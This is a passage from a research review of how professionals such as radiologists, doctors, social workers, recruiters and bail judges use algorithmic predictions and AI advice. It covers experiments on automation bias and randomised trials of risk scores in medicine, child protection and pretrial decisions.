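Measured this way, the algorithm had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided judgements reached 0.88, so the radiologists evidently had information that the algorithm lacked. Yet showing them the predictions did not significantly improve their accuracy. The predictions did influence their estimates, which moved closer to the algorithm's, shrinking the average gap by 18%. The radiologists also took about 4% longer per patient.

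The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by only 4%. Some of that gain may just be agreement with the panel, which had read the same histories.

### Why accurate predictions did not help on average

The average effect was small because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The predictions improved radiologists' performance when the algorithm gave an abnormality a very low probability, and worsened it when the probability was intermediate. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, and worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. A radiologist who made ideal use of the predictions would not do worse on average in any of these groups.

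Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the radiologists gave the algorithm's evidence 26% of its full weight and their own evidence 88%, and that they treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same X-ray. If the radiologists had only underweighted the algorithm's evidence, the prediction would still have helped them, so the harm must come from treating the two as independent.

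Someone who ignores the overlap may even raise her estimate when she should lower it. On average, the radiologists did this when the algorithm's prediction was between 20% and 60%.

The researchers sorted the cases by how ignoring the overlap would change a radiologist's estimate, and then looked at how the predictions had changed the actual errors. The average error was 22 on a scale from 0 to 100.

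| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of cases | Change in average error with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, and no further than it should go | 25% | −9.5 |
| Moves it the right way, but too far | 52% | +3.2 |
| Moves it the wrong way | 23% | +4.2 |

With the predictions, radiologists did much better in a quarter of the cases, but smaller losses in the rest offset this improvement. The effect also varied between radiologists, and 48% of them did better on average.

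The radiologists lowered their estimates when the algorithm gave an abnormality a very low probability, and it helped them most in those cases. This doesn't fit the simplest explanation based on fear of liability, in which radiologists who worry about being sued hesitate to rule anything out, so they raise their estimates when the algorithm's are higher but never lower them.

### The case for dividing up the work

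Agarwal and colleagues then calculated whether each case should go to the algorithm alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the algorithm's prediction. When the algorithm gave an abnormality a very low probability, it did better alone than a radiologist who saw its prediction. When the prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. Radiologists were also no faster with the predictions, so showing them the predictions was worthwhile in few cases.

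The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the algorithm also depends on the cost of a mistake. The researchers priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and tried different costs for a missed abnormality. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the algorithm should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost rises, radiologists should decide up to 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the prediction. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, the division that produced the fewest costly mistakes also saved $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

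Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have argued for a similar separation of roles. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes their proposals. One is to allocate cases by difficulty, which is related to what mammography trials have tested. Others divide the work within a case, for example by having AI prepare the patient's background before the radiologist interprets the image. The X-ray experiment provides no direct evidence for dividing work within a case, and Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to test it.

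The calculation deals with one abnormality at a time, but an X-ray can show several. If a radiologist has to open the image to check the heart, letting the algorithm decide about the lungs saves little of her time. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read as they did in the experiment. If they knew they were receiving only the cases the algorithm could not classify with confidence, they might expect more disease and diagnose it more often.

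### Whether training could correct the errors

The case for separation is strong only while the errors persist. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this, and calculate that if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to them along with the predictions. An organisation might therefore do better to train its staff than to withhold the predictions from them.

The radiologists in the experiment had received some training. They had read about the algorithm's accuracy, seen 50 example patients with its predictions, and answered comprehension questions. They also knew that it used only the X-ray. Evidently this was not enough, but the experiment did not compare different kinds of training, so a better course might still work. A reanalysis that the researchers cite found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from the predictions. Training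 might therefore need to teach people about their own accuracy as well as about the tool. *Do as AI say*, an earlier study of doctors receiving diagnostic advice, suggests starting with a set of test cases chosen to show a system's strengths and weaknesses.

General courses on AI don't seem to be enough to protect people from its errors. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course, which covered how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did so. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into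 the recommendations for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered the original recommendations. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

In the trial, faulty advice led to worse diagnoses than good advice, even among trained doctors. The trial does not show how much of the gap came from doctors believing the errors, because a doctor who spotted all three would still have had less useful help than a colleague in the other group. Separating the two effects would require a third group working without ChatGPT.

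In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a way to reduce the harm from incorrect advice. Seventy-two doctors trained in using AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

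The traffic lights gave doctors new information about which recommendations were suspect, so the gain may have little to do with doctors weighing advice better. The lights may also work less well outside the experiment, because other models can probably detect an error that a researcher has inserted more easily than a natural one, which they might make themselves.

### Pathologists under time pressure

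Hospital staff often have less time per case than these doctors had. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

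The experts' estimates were more accurate in the round with AI. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. Everyone used the AI in the second round, on images they had seen before, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

Direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can lead to a misleading result. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%, the study's automation bias rate), an expert whose unassisted estimate was on the right side followed the AI's advice and moved to the wrong side. In 29 others, the advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. The AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, but slightly more of the changes across the 25% threshold were harmful than helpful.

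Some experts would probably have gone from a right estimate to a wrong one without any advice, because people vary when they repeat an estimate. The study had no group that repeated the task alone to show how often this happens. But the 7% understates how often a wrong AI estimate misleads an expert who was right, because it is a share of all assisted estimates, including the many for which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

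Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more frequent, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in them was larger under the countdown (28 points instead of 19), but there were too few cases to draw a conclusion. The full set of estimates is better evidence, and in it the experts gave the AI 54% of the weight under time pressure and 48% without it. Neither figure is obviously excessive, since averaging two equally accurate, independent estimates would give each a weight of 50%. Rosbach and colleagues also note that time pressure in a hospital usually comes from the number of cases, and that a countdown may not have the same effect.

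### Doctors who could learn from their patients

In everyday practice, professionals can sometimes check a tool against actual outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 doctors the chance to check an AI's labels this way in two online experiments. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a drug and the other half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the doctor rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

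| | Drug works equally for both groups (105 doctors) | Drug is useless (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover with / without the drug | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 70 | 68 |
| Effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

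The doctors followed the labels and still believed them at the end, despite contrary evidence from 60 patients. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public. Following the labels also made the labels harder to disprove. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how that group would have done without the drug. But doctors could still have noticed that treated patients recovered equally often in both groups.

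The labels account for the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings, but they may not explain why doctors thought a useless drug worked at all. People often make that mistake when most patients recover anyway, and there was no group without labels for comparison. The doctors also knew nothing about how the AI had been developed or tested. A doctor in a real clinic might be right to trust a validated classification over her own impression of 60 patients. The experiments are therefore better evidence that professionals can miss a faulty tool than that they are wrong to trust tools in general.

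### Recruiters with a better tool

Athey and colleagues' model implies that people put in less effort when a tool is more accurate. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job that required mathematical skill. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew which candidates were strong. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others received recommendations from a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and they knew how good their tool was.

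Recruiters with the 75% tool spent more time on each application than those with the 85% tool, and were less likely to accept its recommendation automatically. Dell'Acqua also reports that the recruiters with the 75% tool judged candidates more accurately and improved over time. This supports the prediction about effort, and suggests that a better tool can lead people to put in so much less effort that its benefit is cancelled out.

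The difference in accuracy was small, however. Collins (2024), in his critique *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the study's results that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker tool and 74.4% with the better one. Both tools therefore seem to have helped slightly. Accepting every recommendation from the better tool would have given 85%, so its users overrode it too often, or overrode the wrong recommendations. Collins points out that, besides the different accuracy figures, recruiters read that one tool had performed "very well" and the other "well", and this wording may have affected how hard they worked. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

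An employer would therefore do better to check whether staff still read the files, and whether their overrides improve on the recommendations, than to buy a worse tool because of this study.

### Consultants with GPT-4

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4, then a leading language model. On product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality, according to Business Data Solutions' summary, *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026).

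The researchers also designed a business case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Solving it required comparing a spreadsheet with interview notes. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4, one of which had also received an introduction to writing prompts. Unlike the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, this experiment had a group without AI, so it shows that some consultants got the case wrong because they had the tool.

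The study appeared in Organization Science in March 2026, according to the HBS AI Institute (2026), but its data are from 2023. Newer models are far more capable, so the results no longer indicate which tasks are safe to hand over. They do show that even skilled people can struggle to tell when a tool that has just done well on one task will fail on a similar-looking one.

### What expertise protects against

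Experience seems to help people reject wrong advice when they have their own knowledge to check it against. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists gave the AI less weight. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which experienced primary care doctors resisted incorrect AI advice better than medical students did. One of the researchers suggested that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while beginners may treat it as part of the evidence.

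An experiment with 257 medical students is consistent with this. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 73% of cases, so the explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points overall, but they could have lowered it if the AI had been less accurate.

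Relying less on a tool is useful only if the tool is worse than the person using it. In the recruitment experiment, the more experienced recruiters benefited from the weaker tool, but with a better tool they did worse than inexperienced recruiters because they overrode good advice. Experience also gives little protection against errors in combining evidence. In the X-ray experiment, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would gain from the algorithm's predictions. Radiologists' ordinary work doesn't teach them how much their evidence overlaps with an algorithm's. In the experiments with the invented disease, the doctors had no relevant knowledge and behaved much like anyone else.

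### Short sessions on past cases

The answers in the medical experiments did not affect any patient's treatment, and participants might have been more careful if they had. The X-ray experiment provides evidence against this. Its radiologists were about as accurate as those who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The smaller studies lack such checks. *Do as AI say* also notes that a web-based test leaves out doctors' discussions of a patient, in which a colleague might question a bad recommendation.

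In both trials by Qazi and colleagues, half of the cases came with faulty advice. A hospital would probably withdraw a tool that was wrong this often within weeks, so it can't use the trials to estimate the rate of harm among its own patients.

Most of these sessions were also too short to show how people change as they gain experience with a tool. Over a year, a radiologist might learn which of an algorithm's predictions to distrust, or might lose some of her ability to read X-rays without the algorithm. Repeated sessions on past cases could reveal some of these changes, but finding out whether patients become healthier requires a trial with current patients.

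## Randomised trials inside working organisations

Some organisations have tested decision-support tools on current cases, letting chance decide when staff see a tool's output.

### What random access can establish

Random assignment makes the two groups of cases alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody recorded. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, access to the tool must be the cause. Researchers can compare the groups' decisions, such as how many families an agency investigates, and their outcomes, such as how many children are later injured. A tool may change decisions without affecting outcomes. It may also improve outcomes without changing how many families the agency investigates, because staff choose different families.

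These trials measure the effect of having access to a tool, whether or not staff consult it. Suppose access reduces a measure of harm by 5 points and staff consult the tool in 73% of cases. If access has no effect in the other 27%, the average reduction in the cases where they consult it is 5 / 0.73, or about 7 points. A manager deciding whether to buy the tool needs the 5-point figure, because her own staff will not always consult it either.

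### Two child-protection trials

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year reporting possible abuse or neglect, and must quickly decide which families to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to send an investigator.

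For a random group of households, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of being placed in foster care within two years. The score summarised the family's history with the agency, nearly all of which the workers could have looked up themselves. It did not take the new allegation into account. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

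Teams with access to the score chose different children to investigate. They still investigated about 30% of children, the same share as without it, and did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so a manager who checked only these figures would have wrongly concluded that they were ignoring the tool. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6% when it did not. The children whom teams with access decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm later, although that difference was only marginally significant.

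Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with statewide hospital records. Access to the tool reduced hospital visits for injuries by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which chance would produce slightly less than 5% of the time. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but not how to combine them, though it is reassuring that all six fell. The trial detected no change in new reports to the agency or in removals from home.

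The 21% figure is probably too high. It amounts to about 80 fewer injury visits among the roughly 2,300 children in the tool group. Teams chose to investigate about 700 of these children after the first report, and access to the tool did not raise that number, so the benefit would have to come mainly from investigating different children. If the tool changed who received a fifth of the investigations, each changed investigation would have to prevent more than half an injury visit on average. That is possible, because a few children go to hospital very often, but a smaller true effect combined with some luck is more likely.

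The tool may have helped by saving the teams effort. Grimon and Mills suggest that a summary of the family's history left workers freer to think about the new allegation and what had changed at home. Notes from the discussions partly support this. When teams had the tool, the notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to include words about time, such as "new" or "previous". Almost all of the reduction in harm came from complicated reports, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

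A simpler possibility is that seeing any score reminded teams to consider the family's past. Looking up a score cannot explain the benefit, because teams also looked up the other households and found no score. But no group in the trial received a reminder without a number, so the trial could not separate the effect of a reminder from the effect of the number itself.

The researchers also compared the teams' decisions with a hypothetical rule that would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. The trial could not test this rule directly, because state law sometimes requires an investigation regardless of the score. Even under assumptions that favoured the rule, the teams with the tool did about as well in preventing harm. They also investigated Hispanic and low-income children less disproportionately than the rule would have. It is therefore plausible that the teams and the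 tool together did better than either would alone, but the difference in harm was too small to rule out chance.

The second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Giving supervisors access to a risk score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

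Fewer reports may mean that children were safer, or only that more of them were in foster care, where a child may be less likely to be reported again simply because they no longer live with the parents named in the first report. In Colorado, hospital visits fell without a detectable fall in new reports, so the two are not interchangeable as measures of harm. Foster care is also a drastic step for a family, so a full assessment would have to weigh the extra placements against the reports they prevented.

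### The Public Safety Assessment

Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for deciding whether someone should have to pay bail while awaiting trial. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded its development. The tool uses the person's age and eight details of their criminal history to produce one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a flag for the risk of a violent one. A set of local rules then converts these into a recommendation. The tool is simple by current standards. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), its weights appear to come from a logistic regression, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

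Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the assessment from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a random half of hearings, the court official and the lawyers on both sides received it. The official then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment. In a later trial in four Utah counties, judges decided without hearings, from a file containing the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account and the results of any criminal-history search they chose to run. For a random group of defendants, the file also included the assessment.

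The table below shows how often judges departed from the recommendation. The Dane County percentages come from interim data on 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The Utah percentages come from 9,855 cases in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). "Release" means the judge did not require cash bail, though some of these people stayed in jail for other reasons.

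| | Dane County, without assessment | Dane County, with assessment | Utah, without assessment | Utah, with assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the recommendation was release | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Release when the recommendation was not release | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |

Judges in the "without" groups never saw the recommendation, so their figures show how often judges would have disagreed with it anyway. In Utah, judges set bail against release recommendations less often with the tool than they would have without it, though they still overrode 72% of them. Someone who looked only at the "with" columns might conclude from the 72% that the tool had no influence.

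Dane County's judges were initially more lenient than the assessment recommended, and Utah's were much harsher. Seeing the assessment made Utah's judges more lenient overall. In Dane County it hardly changed the total use of cash bail, but it raised the share of decisions that matched the recommendations from about 70% to 76%. A tool's effect on leniency therefore depends on how lenient judges already are, and on the local rules that turn scores into recommendations.

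The final results from Dane County also show a modest effect on decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the assessment was available and 58% when it was not (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). Most of the 13-point difference was made up of people who had to pay $500 or less instead.

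Outcomes did not change detectably. In Dane County, 28% of people whose hearings included the assessment committed or were accused of new crimes before their cases ended, compared with 27% of the others. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. For Utah, Imai and colleagues' figures, broken down by decision and recommendation, imply that about 17% of defendants in the assessment group were rearrested within two years, compared with 16% of the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

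The Utah result could still count as an improvement, since judges demanded cash bail less often without a detectable rise in rearrests. Whether it does depends on how much harm bail causes. Imai and colleagues evaluated the judges' decisions under many assumptions about harm. The more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, the more often decisions made with the assessment were rated better than those made without it.

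### Judging decisions when half the outcomes are missing

Researchers cannot directly count a judge's mistakes, because nobody learns what people given bail would have done if released unconditionally. Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that a randomised trial can overcome this problem.

Take an invented trial with 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the tool, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 140 commit a new crime and 560 do not. With the tool, she also releases 700, of whom 120 commit a new crime and 580 do not. Let N be the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge set bail needlessly for N − 560 people in the first group and N − 580 in the second. Adding the releases that went wrong gives these totals:

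Mistakes without the tool = (N − 560) + 140 = N − 420

Mistakes with the tool = (N − 580) + 120 = N − 460

Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average, so it cancels out. The tool has prevented 40 mistakes, though the total number is unknown.

The method works only if the tool affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. This is very plausible in Utah, where defendants had no hearing where they could learn what the judge had read. It is a little less certain in Dane County, where the lawyers also saw the assessment and might have mentioned it to their clients.

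The method found no improvement in the judge's decisions in the Dane County data. When the outcome was a missed court date or a violent offence, following the assessment automatically would have produced more mistakes than the judge made, whether or not the judge saw it. In particular, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. The judge often overrode the assessment, and on the whole this was better than always following it. This calculation treats imposing needless cash bail and failing to impose it when needed as equally bad. A county that feared violent crime far more than needless bail might judge the results differently.

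An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. It found some evidence that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. This would matter for fairness, but patterns within subgroups of preliminary data can easily arise by chance.

### A parts retailer and Swedish breast screening

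Companies can measure the value of overrides more directly, because profit is easier to measure than justice. *Field Experiment on the Profitability Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts. The merchants' overrides reduced profit by nearly 6% overall, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that past sales are a poor guide to a new product, and the merchants had information the software lacked. Banning overrides would have discarded that information, while limiting them to newer products would have kept most of the benefit.

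A Swedish trial of breast screening changed both how radiologists divided their work and what information they had. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software's risk score determined whether one or two did. The trial included about 106,000 women, and its full results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026).

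Radiologists using the software detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown a 44% cut in readings, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial.

Detecting a cancer does not always help the patient, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Cancers that appear between screenings are better evidence of benefit, since screening missed many of them. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even so, a screening service short of radiologists benefits greatly if the workload falls and the results are no worse.

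The software both guided the readers and decided how many would read each scan, so the trial cannot show how much each change contributed. It does provide real-world evidence for the kind of division by difficulty that Agarwal and colleagues could only calculate from their X-ray experiment. A hospital that bought the same software but kept two readers for every scan would save none of the reading work, and could not assume its detection rate would rise by the same amount.

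### Why some tools helped and others changed little

In Dane County, bail decisions may have had little effect on how defendants behaved. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested there would have behaved differently depending on the bail decision. If judges set cash bail for a quarter of defendants and cannot tell who belongs to that 5%, they would reach a quarter of the group by chance. Even a perfect tool that identified the rest would prevent misconduct by fewer than 4 in every 100 defendants, and the modest changes in decisions that the trial found would prevent far less.

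A risk score cannot identify the people an intervention would help, because it predicts only what happens without one. Imai and colleagues distinguish four kinds of defendant: those who would not be rearrested either way, those who would be rearrested either way, those whose rearrest bail would prevent, and those whose rearrest bail would cause. Someone with a high risk of rearrest might be in the second group or the third, and bail helps only the third. The Colorado social workers may have recognised a similar distinction. A child with a long history and a high score might have had an investigation a few months earlier, so another visit would add little. If workers sent investigators where a visit would make the most difference, that would explain how outcomes improved even though workers did not follow the scores.

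Griffin and colleagues' second explanation for the Dane County result is that the assessment predicted poorly there. The share of people who missed court rose only slightly with the score. Better software would fix a poor prediction but would not make bail more effective. If bail is the problem, the county might gain more from testing a different intervention, such as reminders of court dates.

Accuracy alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the trials. The Colorado tool had an AUC of 0.76, close to the values of 0.64 to 0.73 that a review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found for six pretrial tools. What staff already knew may matter more. Colorado's tool summarised several hundred facts about a family's past for teams that had only minutes to decide. The workers supplied the allegation, which the tool lacked. The Public Safety Assessment summarises nine facts, most of which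 a judge could find in a criminal record. Its marginal value, in the terms of Amin and colleagues' framework, may have been small for someone who had read that record.

It may also have helped that the Colorado teams had trained on examples showing when the score should not decide a case, and that they had to agree on each decision. Grimon and Mills found somewhat greater gains in fairness in larger teams, but team size was not randomly assigned, so larger teams may have differed in other ways. Comparing the Colorado and Dane County trials has the same weakness, because they differed in the tool, the staff, the decision and the outcome, and any of these could explain the contrast.

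The contrast is also less sharp than the headlines suggest. Griffin and colleagues write that the assessment "simply had no effect" on outcomes, but a trial can only rule out effects large enough for it to detect. With as many cases as the Dane County interim data, a change in new crime of less than about 4 percentage points would usually be indistinguishable from chance, and with twice as many cases the limit would be about 3 points. The assessment could therefore have done a little good or a little harm. In Colorado, the main results only just reached or narrowly missed statistical significance. A second trial of each tool could plausibly produce more similar results.

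### Whether organisations that run trials are typical

Few organisations agree to withhold a new tool from a random half of their cases. Griffin and colleagues describe Dane County's commitment to doing so as "rare". An agency that agrees may have better records, more curious managers or closer ties to researchers than most, and may introduce the tool more carefully. In Colorado, managers encouraged the teams to consult the score, and the tool's developers supplied the scores and tracked the random assignments throughout the trial. An agency that buys the software without this support may benefit less from it.

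Local conditions also limit how far the results apply. The Colorado county is richer than average, its population is 92% white, and it investigates 30% of reports, compared with about half nationally. Only 170 children in the trial were Black. Grimon and Mills found that access to the tool greatly reduced investigations of Black children with low scores, but some of the groups they compared had as few as 23 children. The workload saving in Sweden depends on two radiologists normally reading each scan. In the United States, only one usually reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading to remove.

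Organisations that run a trial do not always wait for its results before adopting the tool. Dane County began using the assessment for all defendants in custody on 3 January 2020 (Dane County Criminal Justice Council, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance*, 2019). Its council did not hear the final results until January 2024 (Dane County Community Justice Council, *2024 Year in Review*, 2024), so the county relied on the tool for four years without knowing whether it worked. The Colorado county also extended its tool to every family when the trial ended.

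*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western United States where a technical limitation, not a planned trial, determined whether staff saw a child-protection score. The system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports but not of higher-risk ones. The effects faded after the early months, which the researchers link to established routines and workers' discretion. Vaithianathan also led the development of the Colorado tool, so she had no obvious reason to play down the results.

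Morning and afternoon meetings may differ in ways that randomly assigned groups would not, so this study is weaker evidence about cause. But it had a larger sample and covered a longer period, so its finding that the effect faded should be taken seriously. Grimon and Mills found no such decline among children referred in the first three-quarters of their trial, though their estimates for each period were imprecise. An agency that expects lasting benefits would need to keep measuring them after the first year.

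The bail trials, at least, seem typical of research on risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed both randomised and non-randomised studies and concluded that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

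## What records of deployed systems show about overrides and skill

Few organisations run randomised trials, but most keep some record of what a tool recommended and what staff decided. Because nobody assigned the tool at random, researchers who use these records look for a natural experiment, in which an accident of scheduling, law or software led to similar cases being handled differently.

### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

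Court records, like the bail trials, don't show what detained defendants would have done if released, and a company never learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed in the job. This is called the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or label, exists only for cases in which someone made a particular decision. It makes overrides hard to evaluate. If a judge detains 50 people whom the tool recommended releasing, nobody can tell from the record how many of those overrides were right.

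Because records don't show how detained defendants would have behaved if released, it can be impossible to tell how many judges do worse than a risk tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The share who did worse than the city's risk tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether every detained defendant is assumed to have behaved well after release or every one badly.

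A court's rota can narrow this range. Suppose it assigns 1,000 similar defendants to each of two judges. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 72 miss court or are arrested again. If all 1,000 had been released, the misconduct rate would have been between 7.2% and 47.2%, depending on what the other 400 did. The lenient judge releases 950, of whom 133 miss court or are arrested again. Only 50 outcomes are missing, so the rate for her whole group would have been between 13.3% and 18.3%. Because the two groups are similar, this narrower range also applies to the strict judge's group, apart from chance differences between them.

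With data on dozens of judges, researchers can plot each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, draw a line through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This assumes that the pattern continues beyond the most lenient judges, which is fairly safe when some of them release almost everyone.

### Adding recommendations to existing scores

Judges in Kentucky already had risk scores when the state began recommending how to act on them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this sequence to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction.

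The score ranged from 0 to 24 points and came from a checklist mostly about criminal history. A court officer telephoned the judge and could mention whether the defendant's risk was low (up to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge then decided within a few minutes. From 8 June 2011, a new law recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges could override this by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the score.

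The legislature was asking for much more leniency than judges had shown. About 90% of defendants counted as low or moderate risk, but judges had been waiving money bail for only 32% of all defendants. A cut-off that matched what judges were already doing would have been 4 points, not 14.

Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants, an increase of about 50% from a base of 31%.

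A narrower comparison is between defendants just below and just above the cut-off. After the law took effect, those just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. The gap had been 6.5 points before the law, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and partly because people just above the cut-off more often had a felony conviction. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 points, an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% of defendants just above the cut-off who avoided money bail.

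The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the change may have come from judges hearing it for the first time. To estimate how much, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing it changed decisions by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points afterwards. If judges heard the risk level in every case after the law, they had heard it in about 80% of cases before (7.9 / 9.9). Allowing for this, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or roughly 30% to 40%, near the cut-off where the recommendation changes.

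The 80% figure is rough, because the data cover less than three months before the law. A second check does not depend on that figure. Some defendants faced only minor charges and had no risk factors, so a judge could see they were low risk without a score. Even they became about 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, from a base of 66%.

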